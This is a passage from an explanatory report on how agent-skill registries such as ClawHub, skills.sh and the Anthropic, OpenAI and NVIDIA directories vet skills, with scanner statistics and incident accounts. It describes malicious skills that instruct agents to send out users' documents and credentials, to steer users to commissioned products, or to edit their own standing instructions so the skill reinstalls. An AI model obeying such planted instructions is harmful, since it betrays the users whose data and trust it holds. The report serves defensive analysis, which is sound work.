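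ClawHub therefore has something like the upload queue that Paterson proposed for PyPI, but releases wait only as long as the automated checks take. OpenClaw's automated workflow for publishing plugins allows 30 minutes for this by default. Paterson wanted a wait of days so that people could look at releases too.

### How the software reaches a verdict

ClawHub has used several scanners, and each examines something different.

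| Scanner | What it examines | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Known patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords or destructive commands | Whether the behaviour suits the skill's purpose |
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Harmful instructions in plain language |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the permissions a skill declares | Known malware in other files, and what happens when the skill runs |
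| A.I.G, from Tencent | Instructions, for patterns that make an agent vulnerable | Compiled Python files |

None of these scanners makes the final decision. ClawScan, OpenClaw's own system, gives their findings to a language model along with the skill's contents, the publisher's identity and any moderation history. The model checks whether the skill's behaviour matches its stated purpose and whether the author has disclosed that behaviour. A skill that needs a password for a calendar service can pass if its description explains why.

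OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's risk analysis as parts of an audit, but not VirusTotal. In mid-2026 OpenClaw still included VirusTotal as a source of malware evidence. If OpenClaw has stopped using it, ClawHub has lost the scanner that flagged most of the skills with a malicious verdict in May.

Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one until Tencent fixes the problem. Like Debian's ban on compiled files without source, this rule removes a place to hide code.

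The pipeline that Koc and colleagues describe ends with a digital signature on each approved skill, which OpenClaw had proposed but not built. OpenClaw's current publishing guide doesn't mention signing skills. OpenClaw offers trusted publishing for plugins, but its automated workflow for skills still uses a stored token, the kind of secret that attackers stole in the first LiteLLM attack. Before version 2026.4.8, OpenClaw could also install plugins from ClawHub without verifying the integrity of their files, according to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities.

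### Reports, holds and appeals

People get involved mainly when the software or a user reports a problem. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans obfuscated installation commands and installers that download a script and run it before anyone can reasonably review it, which covers the methods used in the ClawHavoc campaign. The policy also bans flooding the registry with near-identical skills. Publishers can't label a skill with topics such as "official" or "verified", which addresses one of ramimac.me's complaints about skill marketplaces.

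Signed-in users can still report a skill, but OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* no longer lists a number of reports that triggers automatic hiding. The current publishing guide doesn't list a minimum account age either, though OpenClaw's documentation still included a one-week minimum in the spring.

For severe findings, OpenClaw can place a skill or its publisher under a moderation hold, which may hide existing skills and keep new ones hidden until someone reviews the case. OpenClaw lifts the hold if it confirms a false alarm. Banned publishers can appeal through a form. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn a publisher. If the signs persist past a deadline, it may also apply a penalty automatically.

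A publisher whose skill receives a malicious verdict can download the scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version. Honest authors need this information, but attackers can also use it to learn what to disguise. Jia Tan similarly used bug reports about xz 5.6.0 to adjust the backdoor. OpenClaw can ban someone who keeps uploading blocked material, but an attacker with several accounts can keep going after losing some of them.

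### What a clean verdict promises

Pass, OpenClaw's best audit result, means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. OpenClaw calls the audits strong signals but not a guarantee, and tells users to install only content they understand and trust. Its earlier documentation defined "clean" to mean that the scan had found no blocking issue. Under either definition, a clean verdict means that the software didn't find a problem, which is a much weaker claim than saying the skill is harmless.

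Below "Pass", a rating of "Review" means users should read the findings, "Warn" means there is a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means users should not install the skill. OpenClaw assigns a separate risk level based on how much power a skill has. A publishing tool could do only what it claims and still be rated medium risk because it acts through the user's account.

Three of Koc and colleagues' examples show how ClawHub applied the verdicts in May. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login was judged clean because it did this openly, although SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. A controller for Roku televisions was judged suspicious, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could also take commands through channels not properly disclosed in its description. A browser tool was judged malicious because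 it advertised ways to get past websites' bot detection. The tool did not necessarily endanger the person installing it, so the 206 malicious verdicts include some skills that violated ClawHub's policy without attacking their users.

This approach might not catch version 1.1 of Ines's PDF converter, which sends users' documents to an outside address "for quality control". The instruction is stated openly, and warnings about data leaving the machine do little to distinguish suspicious skills from clean ones. SkillSpector gave such warnings for 2.9% of the clean skills and 3.9% of the suspicious ones. Its warnings about dangerous code were much more informative, appearing for 0.7% of the clean skills and 5.2% of the suspicious ones. The language model might still flag the converter because it doesn't need a copy of every document, but that would depend on how the model interpreted one sentence.

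### Disagreement among the scanners

In the May dataset, ClawHub's automated checks labeled 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of these labels, and Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, caution against treating them as ground truth. People had independently verified some of the malicious skills, but the researchers did not release those labels.

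The researchers expected the results of static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector to overlap substantially, but found very little agreement. Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. VirusTotal and SkillSpector had 3,286 flagged skills in common, but would have had about 2,500 in common if each had flagged as many skills at random.

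Much of this disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half of all skills and 91% of those that only one scanner flagged. Koc and colleagues explain that SkillSpector warns about risky abilities, many of them legitimate, while VirusTotal mostly looks for known malware. Low agreement is therefore not evidence that either tool is faulty.

Missing results weaken another of the researchers' comparisons, which they see as a sign that VirusTotal and SkillSpector detect different dangers. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged 14, but SkillSpector had no result for the other 192. It flagged every malicious skill for which it had a result, and the dataset can't show how many of the rest it would have caught. VirusTotal's findings were also part of the evidence for the final verdict, so its higher figure partly reflects how much weight the language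 model gave them.

Neither scanner would have worked as an automatic gate. If ClawHub had blocked everything SkillSpector flagged, it would have removed 32,856 skills, including 13,633 whose final verdict was clean. Blocking everything VirusTotal flagged would have removed 5,225 skills and still left 56 of the 206 malicious ones.

### Why automatic blocking is difficult

A check can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose that exactly 206 of the 67,453 skills are malicious, and that a check catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch about 185 malicious skills and miss about 21. It would also flag about 672 of the 67,247 harmless skills, so nearly four in five of the flagged skills would be harmless.

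If ClawHub blocked skills automatically on this basis, it would remove more than three legitimate skills for every malicious one. PyPI's administrators, who considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high, would presumably reject such a check. The same result would still be useful to human reviewers, who could read all 857 flagged skills in about 43 hours at three minutes each, compared with more than 3,300 hours for the whole registry. Reading the 25,504 skills that ClawHub actually labelled suspicious would take about 1,275 hours.

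The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many malicious skills there are.

| Assumption | Bad skills flagged | Good skills flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 malicious of 67,453 (ClawHub's May verdicts) | 185 | 672 | 22% |
| 1,000 malicious of 67,453 (hypothetical) | 900 | 665 | 58% |
| 341 malicious of 2,857 (Koi's February audit) | 307 | 25 | 92% |

During the ClawHavoc campaign, more than nine in ten of the skills flagged by this check would have been malicious, so it would have made sense to block them automatically and let the 25 or so honest authors appeal. If malicious skills are as rare as ClawHub's May verdicts suggest, a person should review flagged skills before ClawHub blocks them.

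To limit wrongful blocks, ClawHub refuses only releases whose final verdict is malicious, which was 0.3% of skills in May. It lets suspicious releases through with a warning. But 38% of skills were rated suspicious, and users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored warnings from their tools.

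### Malicious skills that the checks missed

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the checks had not blocked. Two led to password-stealing malware and used much the same false installation instructions as ClawHavoc. One of them had a Pass until mid-May. Another contained an oversized file, which some scanners skip. JFrog had publicly identified that skill in March, but it was still available two months later.

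The remaining two skills abused the agent's role as an adviser or representative, and neither needed conventional malware. One offered financial advice but always directed users to products that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched its list of products from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations without releasing a new version for ClawHub to check. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that benefited its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

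Wang and colleagues searched for missed skills on a larger scale with MalSkills, a scanner that looks at how a skill's files work together. Their example is a troubleshooting skill with instructions to collect diagnostic data, a settings file that adds login keys to the data, and a script that uploads it. Each step can look reasonable alone. MalSkills lists sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting a server, then checks whether data from one operation reaches another. A language model assesses the resulting chain.

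On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 93 but wrongly flagged 22. Depending on which of five language models it used, MalSkills caught 70 to 95 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five to 24 of the benign ones. ClawHub's verdicts could presumably change too if OpenClaw switched models.

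The researchers then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620. At least two of the researchers examined each flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, about 90% of which stole data. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the skills scanned, compared with a rate of 5% on the test set. Yet the share of flags that were correct fell from 95% to 65%, because malicious skills made up half of the test set but were rare in the registries.

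ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory all claimed to run security checks, but 262 of the confirmed malicious skills came from these three registries, including 230 from ClawHub. This is good evidence that their checks missed many attacks, but it doesn't show what proportion they missed, because nobody knows how many malicious skills they blocked. Some of the 230 may no longer have been on ClawHub, since the researchers collected skills from its public archive as well as the live registry. They did the work before OpenClaw added SkillSpector, so their count is weak evidence about the current checks.

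### ClawHub and the five approval points

OpenClaw has added serious checks, but ClawHub remains an open registry because no person has to accept a skill before users can install it.

| Approval point | Who can refuse on ClawHub |
|---|---|
| Publication | The author, or whoever controls the author's account or token |
| Admission | ClawHub's software, and staff if a case reaches them |
| Acceptance of updates | The same software and staff |
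| Choice of sources | The user's employer, if it has a policy |
| Installation | The user, or an agent with permission to install skills |

ClawHub differs most from npm and PyPI in how it admits new skills and updates, because its software can block a release before anyone receives it. This protects even the earliest users from attacks that the software detects. If it misses an attack, no human review is required before the skill becomes available. Staff may act later, as they did with the five skills that Unit 42 reported.

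ClawHub runs the same checks on an update from a stolen account as on one from the real author, which is an advantage over registries that trust an established publisher's releases. Users start updates themselves, and according to OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting*, the update command won't overwrite a skill the user has edited unless they force it. To find out what an update changes in a skill they haven't edited, users have to compare the versions.

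An employer can add its own review or block ClawHub, but people who run OpenClaw at home have only the audit page and their own judgement. ClawHub's skill pages include a ready-made request that users can give an agent to install the skill. The agent is asked to inspect the skill's metadata after installation, when the user has already decided to trust the skill.

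## Skill directories that link to code held elsewhere

ClawHub stores every skill it distributes, so OpenClaw can hold back a release, scan those exact files and delete them later. Several other services are link directories, which are searchable lists of skills whose files stay in their authors' own code repositories, usually on GitHub. They are as open to new authors as npm is, but their operators control less of what users receive.

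### How a skill gets listed

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs skills.sh, a directory that had over 600,000 skills in June 2026 (Qu, 2026, *The skills.sh API is now available*). Authors don't submit skills to it. They put a skill in a GitHub repository, and skills.sh lists it once someone installs it with Vercel's command-line tool, also called skills (skills.sh, *Frequently Asked Questions*). When a user types `npx skills add` and the name of a repository, the tool downloads the skill from GitHub and reports the installation to Vercel anonymously, unless the user has turned reporting off. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that new skills enter the directory through these reports. The first reported installation therefore lists a skill whether or not its author wanted that, and an attacker can get a skill listed by installing it once.

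SkillsMP and skills.rest crawl public repositories for skills, without waiting for anyone to install them. They collect the descriptions without vetting what they find, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that SkillsMP displays a star count beside each skill. GitHub users star whole repositories, so a carelessly written skill in a popular project also looks popular.

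Skills Directory is stricter about what it lists, but its installation tool also fetches the files from GitHub.

| Directory | How skills get listed | Checks | Skills counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | A user installs the skill | Outside audits after the first installation | Over 600,000 (June 2026) |
| SkillsMP | Crawling of public repositories | No vetting | 73,193 (January 2026) |
| skills.rest | Crawling of public repositories | No vetting | 25,187 (January 2026) |
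| Skills Directory | Submission | Moderation and an automated scan | 36,109 (March 2026) |

### What the installation command fetches

A git repository stores its history as a series of commits, each a snapshot of all the files. Git computes a commit's hash from the snapshot and the history before it, so altering a commit changes its hash. A branch is a name, often main, that points to the newest commit in a line of work and moves forward whenever the author adds another. An installer that downloads main from GitHub can therefore get different files tomorrow, while one that downloads a commit by its hash gets the same files for as long as the repository exists.

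Vercel's tool normally fetches a branch. Its documentation, Vercel Labs' *skills*, gives an example that uses main and describes an update command that fetches the latest versions, but lists no option for choosing a commit. Two colleagues who run the same command a week apart can therefore receive different instructions, with no version number to alert them.

For each project, the tool writes a lock file containing every skill's source and a hash of its files, according to Mintlify's *lock files*. Mintlify explains elsewhere that for skills installed across all projects, the tool keeps a similar hash and compares it with the current files on GitHub when checking for updates. A hash shows that a skill has changed, but users can't recover the earlier files from it, and the project's lock file doesn't record which commit they came from. This is a problem for another installer, skiletto, when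 it imports Vercel's lock files. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes the newest commit on the default branch as the best pin available, though that may not be the version the user originally installed.

Recording the commit is not difficult. Rosie, a skill installer described in Astro's *docs/lockfile*, writes one line per skill with the branch or tag, the commit hash and whether the user has pinned it. A colleague can use the hash to fetch exactly the same text.

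Users of Vercel's tool have some protection anyway, because an installed skill doesn't change until someone runs the update command. The tool normally puts the files in the project's folder, where a team can save them in its own repository. New users and people who update are exposed to later changes. So is anyone who uses the tool's option to load a skill without installing it, since that option downloads the files to a temporary folder and the text may differ each time.

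### The PDF converter in a link directory

Suppose Ines keeps her PDF converter in a GitHub repository. To publish it on npm, she would have to log in and upload it, and npm would store its own copy under a version number that nobody can reuse for other files. On skills.sh, the converter appears after someone first installs it. Vercel may store a snapshot for display, although skills.sh's *API Reference* allows for skills without one. The installation tool downloads the files from GitHub either way.

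The audits begin only after the first user installs the converter, and they can take a few minutes, so that user has no result to consult. Later users see that the converter has passed.

Some months later, the sentence telling agents to send every document to an outside address appears on the main branch. On npm, Ines or whoever controlled her account would have to upload version 1.1, and GitHub would scan it as a new release. Nobody has to upload anything to Vercel, so Vercel has no chance to hold back the new text, and the next person to install the converter gets it straight from GitHub. A cooldown would also be harder to apply, because npm records when it received each version, but the author's computer sets the date on a git commit.

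When somebody discovers the change, npm can stop serving version 1.1 to everyone. Vercel can hide the converter's page, but the installation command points to a repository on GitHub, so the files remain available until GitHub or Ines removes them. The FAQ tells users to report problems to the author by opening an issue in the skill's repository, where an attacker would be the first to read it. Vercel also provides a contact page and a separate address for security reports.

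Linking has one advantage over uploading, which is that users receive the same files the public can read in the repository, with a history of who changed what. The altered build script in xz was in the release archive but not in git. A directory that links to the repository has no separate archive in which to hide such a script, but this only helps if somebody reads the repository.

### Audits that can outlast the text

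Vercel introduced its audits with three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, and now lists five partners. Vercel promised in *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* to hide skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results. Anyone who follows a direct link to such a skill sees a warning but can still install it. Since version 1.4.0, the command-line tool has also displayed the audit results before installation.

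According to skills.sh, Vercel removes a skill from the directory entirely only if it fails every partner's audit. This rule probably removes very few skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners, including those of the three original partners, on 27,111 skills from the directory. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but three or more flagged only 741, so at most 2.7% could have failed all three partners' audits. With five partners, even fewer skills should fail every audit.

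Each audit record on skills.sh gives the date of the check. The API's standard audit record has no field for a hash of the content the partner examined, so a user can't tell from it whether the result applies to the current files. Vercel calls the audits routine but doesn't promise a new one whenever a skill changes. Snyk's report on a skill about Vercel deployments, displayed on skills.sh (2026), is dated February 16, 2026, but the date alone doesn't show whether the skill has changed since. Socket's report on the same skill, also displayed on skills.sh (2026), includes a hash. A user could compare it with the current files, and Vercel could automate the comparison.

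Snyk and Socket also disagreed about this skill. Snyk rated it high risk because it asked users to give the agent a secret. Socket found that its content matched its stated purpose and treated the handling of the secret as a moderate risk.

Changes to skills after review are a practical problem. In a June test by the security firm AIR, content that changed after review reportedly reached about 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

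A skill can become dangerous without any change to its repository. Skill authors often put made-up web addresses in their examples, and someone else can later register them. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reported that such addresses in 349 skills had begun sending visitors to scams. Pinning those skills to a commit would not have helped, because their text had not changed.

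Vercel advises users to read a skill's SKILL.md before installing it, but that file may not reveal everything the skill can do. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub, including their scripts, in the summer of 2026. Half contained evidence that they could run commands on the user's machine, 31% that they could use the network and 13% that they could reach passwords or other credentials. Few authors filled in the optional field that lists the tools an agent may use without asking. Among the SkillsMP authors who did, 31% listed less than their skill could do. The field doesn't limit what a skill can do, and an author can extend the list in an update.

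### Renamed and deleted repositories

Directory links also break. In December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced skills, Liu and colleagues found that 7,353 of the 42,447 skills they had collected from SkillsMP and skills.rest pointed to deleted repositories. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues assembled 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, Skills Directory and GitHub itself, and found that about 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories the directories named.

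A dead link becomes a security risk if a stranger can take over the address. When users rename their GitHub accounts, GitHub redirects the old repository addresses to the new ones but lets others register the old account name. Someone who registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the original can then supply the files to anyone who follows the old link. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories with enough downloads, which protects well-known projects but not small ones.

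The researchers counted the exposed skills without taking over any repository. They registered the vacant account names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, then kept the accounts so that nobody else could use them. Seven repositories were vulnerable. Of the 121 skills listed from them, 77 came from five repositories on skills.sh and 44 from two on Skills Directory. The skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, although one had 2,032.

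Seven is a minimum, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. As with orphan adoption on the AUR, the new owner would inherit the existing users, but here even the directory's operator might not notice the change. Even on Skills Directory, where moderators had a chance to refuse those 44 skills, a stranger could have replaced the files afterwards.

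Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that directories distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does. They also pointed to the programming language Go, whose package system has no separate login for publishing either but keeps copies of the packages. Vercel already takes snapshots of many skills and computes a hash for each, so it has some of what it would need. Serving those copies would cost more, and Vercel would need permission to redistribute them, which a repository without a licence doesn't give.

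### How many listed skills are malicious

Liu and colleagues studied SkillsMP and skills.rest twice, a month apart, and got very different figures because they asked different questions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* examined how many skills were vulnerable. After removing dead links, duplicates, very short skills and those not in English, the researchers had 31,132 skills left. They used software to search these for 14 patterns, such as hidden instructions or code that sends data to an outside server.

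The software found at least one vulnerability pattern in 26.1% of the skills. The researchers used "vulnerability" broadly, to cover careless programming and risky abilities as well as deliberate attacks. They put 5.2% of the skills in a high-severity group that they thought strongly suggested malicious intent. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the software's findings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerabilities. Those two percentages measure how well it recognised the patterns, which is easier than working out what an author intended.

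In the second study, Liu and colleagues looked for proof of malice. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and used software to pick out 4,287 with suspicious code or instructions. They ran each of these in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then read the logs and code for those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was a calculator whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

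| | skills.rest | SkillsMP |
|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | 25,187 | 73,193 |
| Suspicious on first inspection | 814 | 3,473 |
| Confirmed malicious | 21 | 136 |

The confirmed skills were 0.16% of the total, about a thirtieth of the high-severity share in the first study. One attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, produced more than half of them. The operators removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, though removing an entry from a link directory doesn't delete the author's repository.

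The lower figure is better evidence of malice because the researchers watched the skills run. It is still an undercount, because they never ran the 94,093 skills that looked harmless at first, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds, so an attack that waited longer could go undetected. They also saw each skill only as it was in January, so one that became malicious in February would count as clean.

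Later counts of malicious skills are larger mainly because there are more skills. Paubox's *researchers find thousands of malicious ai skills as technique spreads* reported that the number of malicious skills rose from around 600 to over 3,000 between March and May 2026. The number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 over the same months, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

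### Judging a skill by the project around it

Many skills belong to larger projects, so a link directory can use the project's code as evidence in addition to the SKILL.md. An instruction that looks alarming on its own may make sense beside that code. For example, a skill that reads cloud passwords is less surprising in a repository of tools for managing cloud servers.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged as high risk. They randomly sampled 3,000 of these skills and could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then read parts of each repository and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked suspicious. After this check, 15 skills (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill, and less with caching, so a directory could afford to run it regularly.

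This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms on skills in link directories, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 were safe. Two people checked the 18 repositories still available from a sample of 20 and judged them all benign. With a sample that small, as many as 15% could still be malicious. The model also read no more than three code files per repository and only the first part of each. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill. An attacker could do this more easily by copying somebody else's project.

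### The cloned skills on skills.sh

Attackers did this in the summer of 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that, as part of the campaign, an attacker registered a web address and a GitHub organisation on July 2 that resembled those of a project called paperclipai, then copied the project's entire source code. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, presented the findings in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

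The copied skills were harmless at first. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that they gained trust and installations before the attackers added new instructions. These told agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens and send them to the attackers' servers. An audit of the original text would have found nothing wrong, and a comparison with the surrounding repository would have shown that the skill matched a real project. ClawHub's software would at least have checked the altered text as a new release, though it might not have recognised the danger.

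Zenity responded with a free service called AI Total, which runs a skill in isolation and records what the agent does. Zenity (2026) argued that reading a skill misses attacks that appear only when it runs. This can happen with a skill that fetches its instructions from a website, for example, but running the skill while those instructions are still harmless would miss a later attack too. The service would have to test such skills again each time those instructions change.

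### What the 1.7 million installations count

News reports put the campaign at over 1.7 million installations or downloads. The figure is the sum of the counters skills.sh displayed for one family of related skills. Zenity Labs cautioned that the counters record installations, not separate users, that many of the skills had been in the same repository or referred to one another, and that it didn't know the number of victims.

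Several of the individual counters stood near 300,000. Vercel's tool can install every skill in a repository with one command, which could raise all of their counters at once. Six skills installed together 300,000 times would produce a total of 1.8 million. So the number of times someone installed the malicious family could be much closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. One person may also have installed it on several machines or in several projects. Vercel removes duplicates hourly, but its reports are anonymous, so the counters can't show how many people were involved.

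The total also includes installations from before the attackers added the malicious instructions, and those users were at risk only if they later updated. But it omits people who had turned reporting off, and the tool sends no reports from automated build systems. The total is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims and could be too high or too low.

The installation count is a better measure of how prominent the skills became. Vercel ranks skills by installations, so a high count brings in more users, and this family was still trending when Zenity Labs noticed it on August 1. Zenity also reported that one malicious skill had reached the top 150 of a popular registry, with more than 250,000 installations, and had gone undetected for several months. Popularity did not protect users of these skills or of LiteLLM.

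Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Neither company could remove the copies already on users' machines, so users had to find and delete them by hand. Deleting a skill's folder may not always be enough, since one of the malicious skills Zenity found included a command for the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill.

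## Vendor directories and company allowlists

The skill collections most like a Linux distribution are those where someone other than the author helps decide what is included. Anthropic and OpenAI each run an official directory of other developers' work. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes verified skills for its own products, and many companies keep a private collection for their staff.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories list plugins, which are bundles that can contain skills, connections to outside services, and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session). The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent call tools on someone else's server. A reviewer may therefore have to judge instructions, code and a remote service together.

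### Who reads a submission

Anthropic runs a rules check and a security scan on every version of a plugin. Some findings put a version on hold until a staff member reads it. By default, a reviewer still has to publish each version that passes, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewer reads the files or just confirms the result. In June 2026, Anthropic described its review as basic and automated, with a further check only for plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge.

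Anthropic's rules cover a skill's prose as well as its code. They forbid hidden or encoded instructions, descriptions that don't match what a skill does, and text that tells Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere. They also ban paid product placements, which would rule out the ClawHub skill that steered users towards products that earned its publisher a commission.

Developers submit plugins to OpenAI as ZIP files. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automated checks followed by a review team's decision, after which the developer chooses when to publish. Every skill must pass safety and security scans, which can take two hours according to *Plugin submission errors*. In August, *Submit plugins* listed the risks the scans look for, including unnecessary requests for access and instructions that conflict with safe behaviour.

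If a plugin connects to a server, the developer must give OpenAI's review team a video and eight test cases, including three requests that the plugin should turn down. A plugin made only of skills needs neither, and OpenAI doesn't say how closely the team reads the skills' text. OpenAI keeps plugins with hooks out of the public directory, which removes one way to run code unnoticed, but developers can still offer them for manual installation.

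NVIDIA's product teams write the skills it verifies, so the company is reviewing its own work. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out six steps:

1. The author gives the skill a narrow purpose and explicit permissions.
2. SkillSpector scans the whole folder.
3. The team fixes high-risk findings or records why it accepts them.
4. The team completes a "skill card" that names the owner and describes the skill's uses and risks.
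5. NVIDIA signs the folder.
6. The user, or the user's build system, verifies the signature before installation.

Reviewers should also be able to confirm that the description matches what the code does and that the skill asks only for the permissions it needs. NVIDIA doesn't say whether reviewers work outside the team that wrote the skill. Their judgement matters in the third step because SkillSpector flagged nearly half of ClawHub's skills, many of which were harmless. NVIDIA also tests each skill on a set of tasks.

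### How the collections compare

| Question | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | NVIDIA-verified skills | Private company collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads a submission? | Software; staff read versions on hold | Software and a review team; depth of reading not disclosed | Software and reviewers; their independence not disclosed | Whoever the company appoints, if anyone |
| Are updates read too? | Software scans each one; a person's part depends on the plugin's settings | A changed skill gets its own checks and review outcome; software checks changes to hosted tools | Human review of updates not disclosed | Depends on company policy |
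| Is the content pinned or signed? | Each version is one git commit; signing not disclosed | Each version is a fixed ZIP; signing not disclosed | Signed | The company can pin it |
| Can the operator withdraw it? | Yes | Yes; effect on installed copies not disclosed | Procedure not disclosed | Yes, from the collection |
| Does the operator answer for it? | No, it disclaims responsibility | Not addressed in the submission guide | Not addressed in the verification guide | Depends on its contracts and the law |
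| Can users add unreviewed sources? | Yes, unless an employer prevents it | Yes, by manual installation | Yes, NVIDIA doesn't control the user's agent | Only if the administrator allows it |

Anthropic is the most explicit about responsibility. Its terms require developers to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. It accepts no duty to monitor plugins and can remove one at any time, for any reason. Claude Directory's *Hookify* reproduces a warning from the official directory that Anthropic does not control the files or other software included in plugins.

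Disclaimers like these are common in software, and Debian offers no warranty either, so they don't show that the review is careless. But a company that installs a listed plugin shouldn't assume that Anthropic will pay for the damage if the review missed something.

### The PDF converter in Anthropic's directory

Suppose Ines wants to list her PDF converter with Anthropic, whose procedure is the best documented. She puts the skill in a plugin folder on GitHub, with a README, a licence and a short file of details such as the plugin's name. Anthropic's portal then checks with GitHub whether her account can change the repository. Passing this check shows that she controls the code, but doesn't establish who she is.

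Ines runs the portal's validation. It applies to one commit, so she has to run it again if she changes anything afterwards. She then answers questions about data, including whether the plugin sends any to outside services, which version 1.0 doesn't do. Finally, she confirms a contact address, accepts four statements and submits.

The directory scans the newest commit on the branch Ines chose. If a new plugin fails the security scan, Anthropic rejects the whole submission, and she can appeal once or fix the problem and resubmit. If it passes, she selects "Publish", and by default this sends a request to a reviewer, who puts the version live. Users can then add the converter from Claude's website and use it in chat or in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

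Some months later, the instruction to send every document to an outside address appears on her branch. The directory finds the new commit, through a GitHub notification or at its next scheduled check, and scans it. Meanwhile, unlike skills.sh, it keeps offering version 1.0.

| Outcome for version 1.1 | What happens next |
|---|---|
| It fails the security scan | Users keep getting 1.0, and later versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin |
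| The directory holds it for a reviewer | Someone at Anthropic reads it and decides |
| It passes, with the default setting | Ines selects "Publish" and a reviewer puts it live |
| It passes, with automatic publishing | It goes live without anyone at Anthropic acting |

The scan has a reasonable chance of catching the change, since Anthropic names sending data to an undisclosed destination as a category of failure. But the new sentence discloses the destination to anyone who reads SKILL.md, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the scan compares a new version with the developer's earlier answers about data. A human reader would have clear grounds to refuse the change, because Anthropic's policy lets software collect only the data it needs to do its job.

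Automatic publishing also makes a stolen GitHub account more dangerous. A thief who can change the branch doesn't need Anthropic's portal, because the directory collects the commit and publishes it if it passes. Under the default setting, someone in Ines's Claude organisation must also request publication. That extra step helps even if the reviewer reads nothing, unless Ines makes the request herself without noticing the thief's commit. Anthropic decides which plugins may use automatic publishing, but its guide doesn't give the criteria.

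If Anthropic later agrees to delist the converter at Ines's request, people who installed it stop receiving updates and may lose their copy.

### Services that change after review

A skill's text can stay the same while the service it relies on changes. OpenAI scans each plugin's server once a day after publication, and changes can go live once they pass automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until they are approved. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, users keep the approved description. The scan checks the server's descriptions of its tools, which are only weak evidence of what the server will do with a user's data.

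In an August article on plugin security, Red Hat (2026), which sells a Linux distribution to companies, pointed out that a server's owner can change its responses without touching the plugin's repository. Reviewers of the repository would not see the change. Anthropic has developers separately submit the servers they run, and its ban on fetching instructions from elsewhere gives it grounds to refuse some risky skills, but reviewers still cannot know what a server will return later.

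### What NVIDIA's signature protects

NVIDIA's signature covers every file in a skill's folder except the signature itself. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the strict check should fail if someone adds a file after signing. The check protects only people who run it, and they need a separate program and NVIDIA's certificate to do so.

NVIDIA offers the certificate for download from its skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over the repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together, and the signature check would still pass for anyone who then downloaded all three. A company can avoid this by saving the certificate once and using that copy to check later releases.

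The signature also stays valid after somebody finds that a skill is dangerous, so users with an old copy need another way to learn that NVIDIA has withdrawn it.

### How a company restricts sources

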